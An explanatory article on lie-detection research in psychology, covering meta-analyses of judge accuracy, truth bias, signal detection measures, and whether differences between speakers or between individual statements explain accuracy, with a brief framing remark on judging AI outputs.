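# Speaker Demeanor and Judge Skill in Lie Detection, and What They Mean for Judging AI Outputs

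## How lie-detection accuracy is measured and who can vary in it

In psychology and communication research, lie detection means one person judging whether another is telling the truth. Experiments on it date back to at least 1941. The research is relevant to courts because American judges ask jurors to weigh a witness's manner of testifying. It is now also relevant to AI because developers can make a system's answers sound warmer or more certain without making them truer.

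When a judge is wrong about whether a speaker is lying, the judge may be bad at spotting lies, or the speaker may be someone whom almost everybody misreads. A single accuracy score cannot separate these possibilities.

### The standard experiment

A researcher asks people, the *speakers*, to make statements and decides which of them should lie and when. The researcher therefore knows each statement's *veracity*, meaning whether it is honest or a lie. Strangers, the *judges*, then watch, hear or read the statements and call each one a lie or the truth. In research papers, speakers are called "senders" and statements "messages". Usually half the statements are true, so a judge who guesses can expect to get 50% right.

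Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents reporting lie-detection experiments, with 24,483 judges. In the typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. Most judges were college students. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judges had training, a polygraph or a formal scheme for coding what they heard, and studies in which judge and speaker knew each other.

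The judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Results varied modestly between groups of judges. Half of the 292 groups averaged between 50% and 58%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme results came from studies that had collected few judgments. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which 330 younger and older adults watched videos of a person describing a picture truthfully or falsely, again found performance around chance.

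Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, says the 54% figure applies only to judgments made in real time from the speaker's behavior, with truths and lies equally likely and no evidence or knowledge of motive. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes research in which judges with structured interviewing methods or scoring tools can reach about 70%. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of truths and lies. If judges kept their 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies, they would be correct about 60% of the time when nine statements in ten were true, and about 49% of the time when nine in ten were lies.

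Judges do better on truths than on lies largely because of *truth bias*, the tendency to call more than half of statements truthful when only half are. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges called about 57% of statements truthful, although in most studies only half were.

### Judges in rows, speakers in columns

A table with one row per judge and one column per speaker separates differences between judges from differences between speakers. The table below shows an invented experiment with three judges and four speakers, in which each speaker tells one truth and one lie. Each cell gives the judge's answer to the speaker's truth, then to the speaker's lie.

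| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | truth, truth | lie, lie | truth, lie | lie, truth |
| Judge 2 | truth, truth | truth, truth | truth, truth | truth, truth |
| Judge 3 | truth, truth | lie, lie | truth, lie | lie, lie |

Score each cell first for accuracy, by counting how many of its two answers are right:

| Correct answers | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Judge ability |
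|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 63% |
| **Speaker detectability** | 50% | 50% | 83% | 33% | 54% overall |

The row averages give *judge ability*, the share of statements a judge classifies correctly. The column averages give *speaker detectability*, how often judges classify a speaker's truths and lies correctly. Some papers call speaker detectability *transparency*.

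Now score the same cells again, ignoring whether the answers are right and counting only how often the judge said "truth":

| Judged truthful | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Judge credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38% |
| **Speaker credibility** | 100% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 63% overall |

Here the rows give *judge credulity*, the share of statements a judge calls truthful, whether or not they are. The columns give *speaker credibility*, how often a speaker is believed, whether lying or not.

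Ana and Ben both have a detectability of 50%, but all three judges believe both of Ana's statements, while two of the three disbelieve both of Ben's. Carla is easy to read. Dev tends to mislead people, and Judge 1 gets both of Dev's statements wrong. Judges 1 and 2 tie on ability, even though Judge 2 called all eight statements true.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *T* be the share of truths that get the answer "truth", and *L* the share of lies that get it. With equal numbers of truths and lies,

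accuracy = ½ + (*T* − *L*)/2

share judged truthful = (*T* + *L*)/2

Accuracy depends on the difference between the two shares, and believability depends on their sum. The formulas hold for a row, a column or the whole table. In the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had separate figures, *T* was 61.34% and *L* was 52.45%, which gives 54.45% correct and about 57% judged truthful. The two scores can vary separately, and across those groups the correlation between the share judged truthful and the share correct was −0.008. One score determines the other only at the extremes. For example, a speaker whom everyone always believes, like Ana, must have a detectability of 50%.

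To separate a speaker's detectability from their credibility, a study needs both truths and lies from that speaker, but in the typical study each speaker contributes only one statement. Suppose the experiment had included Ana's truth but not the lie. All three judges would have scored as correct, and nobody could have said whether Ana was easy to read or merely believable.

In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) used data from fifty people who judged one another. Each person answered eight short questions, on matters such as a favorite vacation destination or their parents' occupation, and lied on four of them. Each also judged everybody else's answers, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points among judges and 8 among speakers. The share of answers judged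 truthful averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 9 points among judges and 8 among speakers. These judges therefore differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they told lies from truths.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Percent correct is an imperfect measure of a judge's ability because it also depends on how readily the judge says "lie". In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) instead recommend signal detection theory, a framework long used in research on perception and memory.

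In this theory, each statement gives the judge an impression of falsehood that varies in strength. If the judge can tell lies from truths at all, lies produce stronger impressions on average, though the two ranges overlap. The judge says "lie" when the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression from lies and the average impression from truths, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold, or how strong an impression the judge needs before saying "lie". Researchers calculate both from two proportions: *H*, the share of lies the judge calls lies, and *F*, the share of truths the judge calls lies.

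*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the judge cannot tell lies from truths. A positive *c* means the judge is reluctant to say "lie".

Consider two invented judges who each assess 50 truths and 50 lies:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
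| Lies called lies | 27 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Truths called truthful | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Credulity | 50% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.00 | 0.85 |

Both judges match the average accuracy in the literature, but they are not interchangeable. Judge A misses 23 lies out of 50 and wrongly accuses 23 honest speakers, while Judge B misses 38 lies and rarely accuses an honest person. Judge B is also slightly more sensitive than Judge A, but Judge B's high threshold for calling something a lie keeps this from showing in the accuracy score. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, Judge B would be correct about 56% of the time.

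The choice between percent correct and *d′* hardly matters when comparing whole groups of judges. Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of 0.988 between the two measures. Their average *d′* was 0.24, which would give at most 54.79% accuracy with the threshold in the ideal place. The judges' actual accuracy was 54.45%, so truth bias lowered it by only about a third of a percentage point. The choice matters more when comparing individual judges, as A and B show. On short tests, *d′* can also be undefined, as it is for Judge 2 in the earlier table, who never says "lie" and so has an *H* and *F* of zero.

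### Poor accuracy that is still well above chance

*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzes 14 earlier experiments from five countries, with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgments, to examine whether 54% accuracy is bad. It concludes that performance can be poor in an absolute sense and still, statistically, substantially better than chance. Percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated in these data, but the same performance can be described very differently depending on which measure is used. The raw and signal detection measures of bias diverged, so a researcher's choice of measure can affect how biased the judges appear.

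Accuracy of 54% is poor compared with 100%, but it is still better than chance because the 4-point margin is large relative to its likely error. That error shrinks as judgments accumulate. If 32,776 judgments were all independent, the standard error would be about 0.28 percentage points, and even 51% would be more than three standard errors above chance. Bond and DePaulo also compared judges' performance with the spread among judges. They found an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations, larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a compilation from social psychology. Levine, Daiku and Masip conclude that rounding 54% down to chance is a factual error. They attribute the small standard errors to how little judges differ from one another, so the statistical strength of the 54% result depends partly on that low variation.

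Judgments are not really independent, though, since many concern the same speakers. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, illustrate the effect with synthetic data modeled on a real experiment with 106 judges and 40 videos. When they averaged over the videos, the 95% interval for mean sensitivity ran from −0.09 to 0.10. When they allowed for some videos looking more deceptive than others, it ran from −0.38 to 0.37, about four times as wide. A study with many judges can still give an imprecise estimate for people in general if it samples too few speakers.

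### What a speaker gives the judge to work with

One speaker may be easier to read, or easier to believe, than another. To explain why, Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, separates three things that researchers often conflate.

A *cue* is one specific behavior that an observer can count or time, such as a glance away, a speech error or the number of details in a story. *Demeanor* is the overall impression that many such behaviors make together, such as confidence, friendliness or nervousness. *Content* is the meaning of what the speaker says. An observer can treat the same detail as a cue or as content. If a man says he came home on the 9:40 train, an observer who adds the train to a count of details is treating it as a cue, while one who asks whether a 9:40 train ran that night is treating it as content and needs to know something about the trains.

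Levine notes that other researchers divide things differently and list plausibility as a cue. He regards it as a property of content because it depends on what the listener already knows. He also has a stake in the distinction, since he thinks interviewers should ignore cues and demeanor and attend to what people say. His reason is that many speakers' demeanor does not match their honesty. For example, an honest autistic person may seem deceptive to others.

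Bond and DePaulo's comparison of media partly fits Levine's view. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone, and 54.0% with both picture and sound. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. Watching a face seems to add little once the words are available. But transcripts still contain countable verbal cues, so this result doesn't show that readers were using content in Levine's sense.

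Demeanor mainly affects credibility. If a speaker is equally confident when lying and when telling the truth, *T* and *L* rise together, so the speaker is more believable but no easier or harder to detect. Demeanor helps a judge detect lies only to the extent that it changes when the speaker lies.

### What "accuracy depends on the speaker" means

The claim that accuracy depends on the speaker is about how accuracy varies across the table, so the average cannot establish it. Suppose every judge in one table scores 54%, while detectability ranges from 30% for some speakers to 80% for others. In a second table, every speaker has a detectability of 54%, while the judges' scores range from 30% to 80%. Both tables average 54%. Accuracy depends on the speaker in the first table, because replacing the speaker can change it a great deal while replacing the judge changes nothing. In the second table,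 it depends on the judge.

The claim is also consistent with judges having some skill. If they all had the same modest skill, the rows would be identical and the average would still exceed 50%. Judges who hardly differ when working unaided might still all do better with evidence or a good interviewing method, as the 70% figure suggests.

Raw accuracy averages differ by chance even when the judges or speakers are identical. A judge with a true accuracy of 54% who assesses 16 statements will typically score about 12 points above or below that figure, so a group of identical judges would seem to include a few gifted ones and a few hopeless ones. Any estimate of how much judges and speakers really differ has to remove this noise, and the estimates that do so find much larger differences in detectability among speakers than in ability among judges. A speaker's average can also mislead, because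 one badly told lie may make the speaker seem transparent. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message* therefore treats speakers and their individual statements as separate sources of variation.

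## Meta-analyses comparing differences among judges and among speakers

Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, estimated how much the judges in a study differ from one another, and how much the speakers do, after removing differences due to chance. Their 2006 meta-analysis had mainly estimated judges' average accuracy. For the 2008 paper, they collected 142 documents covering 247 samples of judges, with 19,801 judges and 2,945 speakers. As in the 2006 meta-analysis, the judges assessed strangers in real time without special aids.

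Meta-analyses have found that judges hardly differ in their ability to detect lies. Judges differ more in how readily they believe people, and the largest differences are among speakers, in how readily people believe them.

### Why short tests exaggerate differences

Equally skilled judges can get different scores by chance, especially on short tests. If a judge with a true accuracy of *p* assesses *n* equally hard statements, the standard deviation of the judge's score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 54% accuracy, this is about 25 percentage points on a test of four statements and 2.5 points on a test of 400.

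The spread among judges in any one study therefore mixes real differences in ability with noise, and there is more noise when the test is short. Bond and DePaulo used this to separate the two. They took the standard deviation of the judges' scores in each sample, *s*, and fitted an equation relating it to the number of statements:

*s* = *a* + *b*/√*n*

As the test gets longer, *b*/√*n* shrinks toward zero, leaving only the intercept *a*. This intercept is the *measurement-corrected standard deviation*, an estimate of how much people differ apart from chance.

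For judge ability, *a* was 0.80 percentage points and *b* was 45.75. On a test of 20 statements, the equation gives a spread of 0.80 + 45.75/√20, or 11.0 points. If every judge had a true accuracy of 54%, chance alone would produce a spread of 11.1 points. The table below shows the same comparison for other test lengths.

| Statements per judge | Spread predicted by the equation | Spread from chance alone |
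|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

On tests of the usual length, judges' accuracy scores vary about as much as they would if all the judges were equally skilled. Bond and DePaulo found that chance alone could account for both the range from the worst judge to the best and the accuracy of the best judges.

High individual scores can arise by chance, so they are weaker evidence of skill than they appear. In the typical study from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, 41 judges assessed 16 statements each. If all 41 had a true accuracy of 54%, there would be a 62% probability that at least one got 13 or more right (81% or higher) and a 53% probability that at least one scored 25% or lower.

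### The four corrected spreads

Bond and DePaulo applied the same method to all four quantities in the judge-by-speaker table. For speakers, *n* is the number of judges, because a speaker's score becomes steadier as more people judge the speaker. The variances in the last column are the standard deviations squared.

| What varies | Corrected standard deviation (points) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | 0.80 | 0.6 |
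| Judge credulity | 5.13 | 26.3 |
| Speaker detectability | 5.49 | 30.1 |
| Speaker credibility | 11.58 | 134.1 |

If these figures are right and each quantity follows a bell curve, about 95% of judges would have a true accuracy between 53% and 56%, so it would hardly matter which of them judged. About 95% of speakers would have a detectability between 44% and 65%. About a fifth of speakers would fall below 50%, meaning that judges would get them wrong more often than right. Credibility would vary even more, with about 95% of speakers between 34% and 80%.

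The standard deviation for speaker credibility is more than 14 times the one for judge ability. The ratio of the variances is the square of that, which is over 200. Variance is the natural unit for dividing up influence because the variances of independent sources, unlike their standard deviations, add up to the total. Both ratios describe the same data, although the larger one sounds more dramatic.

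Both ratios also compare a measure of belief with a measure of accuracy. For accuracy alone, the fair comparison is between speaker detectability and judge ability. Detectability varies about 7 times as much as ability in standard deviation, or about 47 times as much in variance. Levine, Daiku and Masip cite the ratio of 7 when they argue that researchers should worry more about having too few speakers than too few judges. For belief alone, speaker credibility varies about 2.3 times as much as judge credulity in standard deviation, or about 5 times as much in variance.

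Whether a statement is true also affects whether judges believe it. In the 2006 data, judges believed 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies, each about 4.44 points from the midpoint. When half the statements are true, the standard deviation in belief due to veracity is therefore about 4.44 points, compared with 11.58 points for speaker credibility and 5.13 points for judge credulity. A speaker's general believability accounts for nearly seven times as much variance in belief as whether the speaker is telling the truth.

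### Speakers who are believed whether or not they are lying

Bond and DePaulo also found a correlation of .39 between how often judges believed a speaker's truths and how often they believed the same speaker's lies. This tendency of people who seem honest when telling the truth to also seem honest when lying is called *demeanor bias*.

The correlation could have been negative. If speakers differed mainly in transparency, judges would believe the most transparent ones when they told the truth and disbelieve them when they lied. Let *C* be a speaker's credibility and *D* the amount by which their detectability exceeds 50%. From the formulas for accuracy and believability given earlier, the share of judges who believe the speaker's truths is *C* + *D*, and the share who believe the lies is *C* − *D*. It follows that

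covariance of the two shares = variance of *C* − variance of *D*

A positive correlation therefore means that speakers differ more in credibility than in detectability, as the corrected standard deviations also show. But the correlation of .39 is moderate, so how believable speakers are when honest explains only about 15% (.39 squared) of the variation in how believable they are when lying.

The matching calculation for judges correlates their accuracy on truths with their accuracy on lies. Differences in skill should make this correlation positive, since a skilled judge does well on both, but differences in credulity lower it, since a credulous judge does well on truths and badly on lies. The covariance equals the variance of ability minus the variance of credulity. Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of −.09.

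This small correlation fits their other results well. With a spread of 0.80 points in ability and 5.13 in credulity, a test with eight truths and eight lies should produce a correlation of about −.08. It is so close to zero mainly because a score based on eight statements is very noisy. The expected correlation would still be negative, at about −.05, if the spread in ability were 3 points, so the result doesn't show that differences in ability are negligible. The correlation can show little more than that judges differ more in credulity than in ability.

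### Whether the pattern recurs in other conditions

A pooled result can hide differences in skill that appear only in some situations. Perhaps judges differ when the speaker has something to lose, or when they have seen how the speaker normally behaves. Bond and DePaulo therefore repeated the analysis on 17 subsets of the studies.

Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, found that the pattern held whether judges saw the speaker, heard the speaker or both, and whether or not the speaker had an incentive, such as a prize for getting away with the lie. It also held regardless of how long the speaker had to prepare, whether speaker and judge interacted, how experienced the judge was, and whether the judge had seen how the speaker behaved when honest.

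This makes it unlikely that one unusual kind of experiment produced the overall result. It is weaker evidence that the statistical method is sound, because all 17 subsets went through the same procedure. If that procedure understates differences among judges, it would do so in every subset.

New experiments are a better check. Law and colleagues suspected that speakers' words might hinder judges who were good at reading faces and voices, so they had 123 English-speaking students in Sydney judge 12 recordings of people speaking German. Some recordings had both picture and sound, and others had only one. The topics ranged from favorite music to abortion and skipping school.

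The students were right 45.4% of the time, significantly worse than chance. Law and colleagues suggest that some speakers' demeanor may not have matched their honesty. For a test of 12 statements, the 2008 equation predicts a spread in judge ability of 14.0 points, and the observed spread was 14.7, so removing the words did not reveal a group of good judges. The students also took tests of intelligence, personality, hearing and emotion recognition, but none of the scores correlated with accuracy after a correction for the number of comparisons.

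A second experiment, with 117 native German speakers and 18 recordings, found an accuracy of 55.7%. The observed spread among judges was 10.6 points, compared with the 11.6 points predicted by the equation.

Law and colleagues also calculated *coefficient alpha*, which estimates how much of the variation in test scores reflects stable differences rather than noise. Researchers usually want a value of about .70. For judge ability, alpha was .15 in the first experiment and .03 in the second, so a judge who did well on some recordings was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well on the rest. The correlation between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies was .18 in the first experiment, which just reached statistical significance, and −.14 in the second, which was not significant. The first correlation could reflect either a real but weak skill or luck, and the second is no reason to prefer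 skill as the explanation.

The results for speakers are harder to interpret. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of detectability was 23.4 points, while the 2008 equation predicted 9.8. For credibility, it was 23.5 points, while the equation predicted 13.7. Law and colleagues take this as support for the view that the speaker matters most. However, they treated each recording as a separate speaker, although the recordings came from a pool of ten people. In the first experiment, only one person told both a truth and a lie.

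A single recording is not enough to separate detectability from credibility, which is probably why the two spreads were so close: 16.3 and 17.0 points in the first experiment, and 23.4 and 23.5 in the second. The experiments show that some recordings are much easier to judge than others, but they cannot establish the same about the people recorded.

Testing the same judges twice is a more direct way to look for skill. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students watched video clips in two sessions a week apart and tried to tell liars from truth-tellers. Their performance in one session did not significantly predict their performance in the other when the clips showed adults giving true or made-up accounts, but it was highly reliable when the clips showed children answering yes-no questions about a transgression. The students found all the types of lie difficult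 to detect.

The result for adults agrees with the meta-analysis, but the result for children does not. That disagreement deserves some weight because a retest measures stability directly, without extrapolating to an infinitely long test. Judges may differ consistently in how well they judge one narrow kind of statement without differing much in a general ability to detect lies.

### How well the correction works for judges

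The same issue of *Psychological Bulletin* carried two responses to the meta-analysis. O'Sullivan objected that it had neglected evidence about expert judges. Pigott and Wu objected to the way Bond and DePaulo had combined standard deviations. They compared this approach with the usual methods of meta-analysis and suggested refinements. In their reply, Bond and DePaulo ran several alternative analyses and reported that all of them gave similar results.

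Two features of the original method still deserve a closer look, because both make judges seem more alike than they are.

First, the benchmark for chance assumes that every statement is equally hard. If a test had 20 statements, ten so obvious that everyone got them right and ten so misleading that everyone got them wrong, every judge would score exactly 50% and chance would produce no spread in scores. Real tests are less extreme, but any variation in difficulty reduces the spread we should expect from identical judges.

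In the second German experiment, if all 18 recordings had been equally hard, chance alone would have spread the judges' scores by 11.7 points, more than the 10.6 points Law and colleagues observed. The judges would then seem more alike than equally skilled judges, which makes no sense. Allowing for how much the recordings differed in difficulty lowers the chance figure to about 10.4 points, just under the observed spread.

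The same adjustment can be made for 20 statements. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is between the values in the two German experiments, chance produces a spread of 10.2 points instead of 11.1. The equation predicts a spread of 11.0 points, which is then more than chance can explain and leaves about 4 points of real difference in ability (√(11.0² − 10.2²)).

The regression avoids this problem, because it estimates *b* from the data and does not take it from the formula for chance. It has a different weakness, which is that it adds standard deviations together. Real differences and chance are independent, so their variances should be added instead:

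*s*² = *σ*² + *c*²/*n*

Here *σ* is the real spread in ability and *c*/√*n* is the spread due to chance. Plotted against 1/√*n*, the total spread follows a curve that flattens out as tests get longer. A straight line fitted to short tests misses this flattening, so it meets the vertical axis too low.

Suppose judges' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With an average accuracy of 54% and equally hard statements, the observed standard deviation would be 14.7 points on a test of 12 statements and 11.5 points on a test of 20. A straight line through these two results has an intercept of 0.7. An intercept of 0.80 is therefore about what the method would produce if the true standard deviation were 3 points and all the tests were of ordinary length. The literature also includes some long tests, which would bring the intercept closer to the true standard deviation.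 How far 0.80 is below the true value depends on how many long tests there were and how much weight they received.

A reliability estimate also suggests that the real standard deviation in judge ability is above 0.80 points. Law and colleagues report that Bond and DePaulo's own analyses put coefficient alpha for judge ability at .13, and they reasonably treat this very low value as evidence against stable differences. Yet on a test of 20 statements with an observed standard deviation of 11.0 points, an alpha of .13 implies a real standard deviation of about 4 points. A real standard deviation of 0.80 would imply an alpha of about .005. The reliability figures are rough, though. For judge credulity, Law and colleagues report .43 by one formula and .75 by another.

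The best check is a test long enough to need little correction for chance. In the data that Levine, Daiku and Masip analyzed, each judge assessed about 387 answers. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points among judges, and chance alone would produce about 2.5. Removing the effect of chance leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, but because the published figure is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 2.4. The sample was only 50 people judging one another's short answers, so it can't establish how much judges differ on other kinds of lie.

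This evidence fits a standard deviation in judge ability of one to four points better than a standard deviation below one point. The headline ratios depend heavily on dividing by the smaller figure. If the standard deviation is 3 points, speaker credibility varies about 4 times as much as judge ability, rather than 14 times, and speaker detectability varies less than twice as much. The same straight-line problem would also make the speaker figures too low, so the true ratios are probably somewhat higher.

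The claim that judges differ little in ability still holds. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a judge who is better than about 97% of judges would be right only about 60% of the time. Judges also still vary more in credulity than in ability. In the long test, credulity had a standard deviation of 9 points, and chance can explain very little of that.

### How well the correction works for speakers

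The estimates for speakers rest on weaker evidence than those for judges. They come from far fewer samples, and the whole collection has nearly seven judges for every speaker. Studies use fewer speakers for practical reasons. As Levine, Daiku and Masip point out, a researcher can test judges in groups but must run speakers one at a time, sometimes through an hour-long scenario, and then edit the recordings.

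They used their own data to test how having few speakers affects a study's results. For each combination of numbers of judges and speakers, a computer simulated 20,000 experiments by drawing judges and speakers at random, picking one judgment for each pair, and averaging the judgments. The results depended more on the total number of judgments than on the number of judges, and experiments with too few speakers risked producing idiosyncratic findings. If detectability has a standard deviation of 8 points, as it did in their data, the expected error from the choice of speakers in a two-speaker study is almost 6 points, however many judges take part.

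A larger problem is what the correction leaves in. For judges, an endless test means an endless supply of statements, so the peculiarities of any one statement average out. For speakers, it means an endless supply of judges, all responding to the same few statements. More judges cannot reveal whether a speaker who told one lie badly usually lies badly. With *k* statements from each speaker and unlimited judges, the spread among speakers is

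√(variance among speakers + variance among statements/*k*)

When *k* is 1, variation between speakers can't be separated from variation between statements. With larger values of *k*, speaker averages still contain a lot of statement variation. Suppose that all speakers were equally transparent, but that individual statements differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 points. Speaker averages over eight statements would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points. In the data of Levine, Daiku and Masip, who had eight answers from each speaker, it was 8 points. Much of the apparent difference between speakers could therefore come from differences between their answers. When *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message* estimated the two separately, the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker did not hold up.

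The correlation of .39 is less affected by this problem because it compares a speaker's truths with the same speaker's lies, and an oddity in one statement cannot by itself make judges believe a different one. The correlation is evidence that credibility depends partly on the speaker, but it doesn't show whether some speakers' lies are easier to tell from their truths.

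## Studies that separate the speaker from the individual statement

A speaker whose only recorded lie fools nobody may be a transparent liar, or an ordinary liar who told one bad lie. A researcher needs several statements from each person to find out which.

### How truth bias imitates transparency

Truth bias adds to the confusion because it makes judges right more often about truth-tellers than about liars. In the invented example below, judges cannot tell lies from truths, but they find some speakers more believable than others.

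| | Judged truthful, lying or not | Correct on truths | Correct on lies | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 85% | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Farid | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Grace | 55% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

When each of the three speakers records a truth and a lie, all three have a detectability of 50%. But if Elena records only a truth and Farid only a lie, Elena's detectability appears to be 85% and Farid's 30%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that Elena is easy to read and Farid is a skilled liar.

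The same thing happens when the speakers don't differ at all. If ten of 20 speakers exactly like Farid tell a truth and the other ten tell a lie, the truth-tellers score 70% and the liars 30%. The standard deviation of their scores is 20 points.

At the lower rates of belief in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, judges would be right about truth-tellers 61% of the time on average and about liars 48% of the time. If each speaker made only one statement, this gap alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.9 points across speakers, more than the 5.49 points Bond and DePaulo later estimated for speaker detectability. Truth bias may not have produced their estimate, though, because speakers in some of the studies told both truths and lies, and averaging over both cancels the effect.

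### Eighty speakers with four statements each

In the most direct test, *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) reanalyzed judgments of videos from a free research collection. *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017) describes the collection, which contains 320 videos of 80 people, with 20 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

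Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*, describes a study by Volz and colleagues in which each speaker made four videos. Speakers told the truth in two, praising someone they liked and criticizing someone they disliked, and lied in the other two, criticizing someone they liked and praising someone they disliked. The researchers divided the videos into sets of 16, balanced by race, sex and type of statement. Almost 3,000 judges each watched one set, giving more than 45,000 judgments, or about 140 per statement and 560 per speaker.

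The analysis estimated the influence of judges, speakers and statements at the same time. It could separate speakers from statements by comparing statements by the same speaker with statements by different speakers. If some people are generally transparent, two statements by one person should be more alike in how hard they are to judge than two statements by different people, but if only the statements differ, they should be no more alike.

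Statements explained 21% of the variance in accuracy. Speakers did not differ reliably. Judges explained less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy, but 12% of the variance in the answers themselves ("lie" or "truth").

Most of the 21% comes from whether the statement was true, not from how well or badly people lied. Whether it was true accounts for 16.8 percentage points, and truth bias can explain nearly all of that. According to Young, judges believed about 71% of truths and 69% of lies, so they were right about 71% of truths and 31% of lies. Each of these accuracy rates is 20 points from the average of 51%, which gives a variance of 0.20², or 0.04. An outcome that is right about half the time has a total variance of 0.25, so the difference between truths and lies should explain about 16% of it.

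The rates at which judges believed truths and lies were each only 1 point from their average of 70%. By the same calculation, whether a statement was true explains about 0.05% of the variance in judges' answers. Knowing whether a statement was true would hardly help predict what judges answered, though it would help a lot in predicting whether they were right.

That leaves about 4 percentage points of the 21% for everything else about a statement. If the published percentages are roughly shares of ordinary variance, accuracy varied among lies, or among truths, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Some lies were harder to catch than others, but the differences were not large.

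### How a speaker can matter without being easier to read

The result for speakers is easy to misread, because it concerns accuracy averaged over a speaker's truths and lies. As before, let *C* be a speaker's credibility and *D* the amount by which their detectability exceeds 50%. Then

accuracy on the speaker's truths = *C* + *D*

accuracy on the speaker's lies = 1 − *C* + *D*

Judges' average accuracy across a speaker's truths and lies is ½ + *D*, which does not depend on credibility. Their accuracy on truths minus their accuracy on lies is 2*C* − 1, which does not depend on detectability. A speaker's demeanor can therefore make their truths easy to judge and their lies hard, or the reverse, without changing the average.

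Elena and Grace both have a detectability of 50%, so an analysis of average accuracy would find no difference between them. But judges catch 15% of Elena's lies and 45% of Grace's, so the chance of catching a particular lie depends on which of them told it.

Volz and colleagues found that the accuracy of judgments about both truths and lies varied from speaker to speaker, which they consider consistent with the idea that accuracy depends on whether speakers appear honest when they tell the truth and dishonest when they lie. But the differences in these videos were small. Some speakers were more believable than others whether or not they were lying, and Young describes that effect as very small.

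### How much weight the result can bear

This finding of no difference is unlikely to be due only to too little data. With four statements each, 80 equally transparent speakers would have average scores with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, mostly because of differences between statements. If the speakers' detectability also varied with the standard deviation of 5.49 points estimated in 2008, the standard deviation of their average scores would be about 7.8 points. Eighty speakers are enough to tell these apart fairly reliably, so the result is evidence against differences that large among the people in these videos.

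It is harder to say whether this applies to other speakers, because the judges could barely tell lies from truths. Their accuracy figures imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.06, a quarter of the 0.24 average in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data. This low average suggests that few of the lies in the videos were easy to detect, although speakers could still have varied, with a few transparent ones offsetting a few misleading ones.

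Levine has proposed that judges do better than chance mainly because a few liars are transparent. Suppose everybody catches obvious lies, and judges believe all other lies as often as they believe truths. By a rough calculation, about one lie in seven would then have to be obvious to produce the results in the 2006 data. In the Miami videos, it would be about one in 35, or four or five of the 160 lies. With so few obvious lies, it is hard to learn whether they tend to come from the same people.

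The speakers were also alike in ways that might matter. They were young adults, many of them psychology students, and the videos were brief. Young notes that attractiveness and social and emotional skills can affect credibility but may have varied little in this group. Speaker effects might have been larger if the speakers had included practiced salespeople, anxious teenagers and people speaking a second language, but nobody can tell from these data how much larger.

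The near-zero figure for judges also needs caution, because each judge saw only 16 statements. Taken literally, a share of 0.01% means that judge ability had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. But chance alone would give the scores of equally skilled judges a standard deviation of about 11.1 points. A real standard deviation in ability of 2 points would raise this to 11.3, which is hard to distinguish from no difference even with 3,000 judges. A standard deviation of 3 points would raise it to 11.5 and should have been visible. The result therefore fits the lower part of the one-to-four-point range suggested by earlier data. Skilled judges may also have had little chance to stand out, because there was little to detect.

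Differences between judges explained 12% of the variance in their answers, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in how often individual judges said "truth". The judges varied widely in how trusting they were, but the more trusting ones were no better at telling lies from truths.

### Whether other experiments make the same separation

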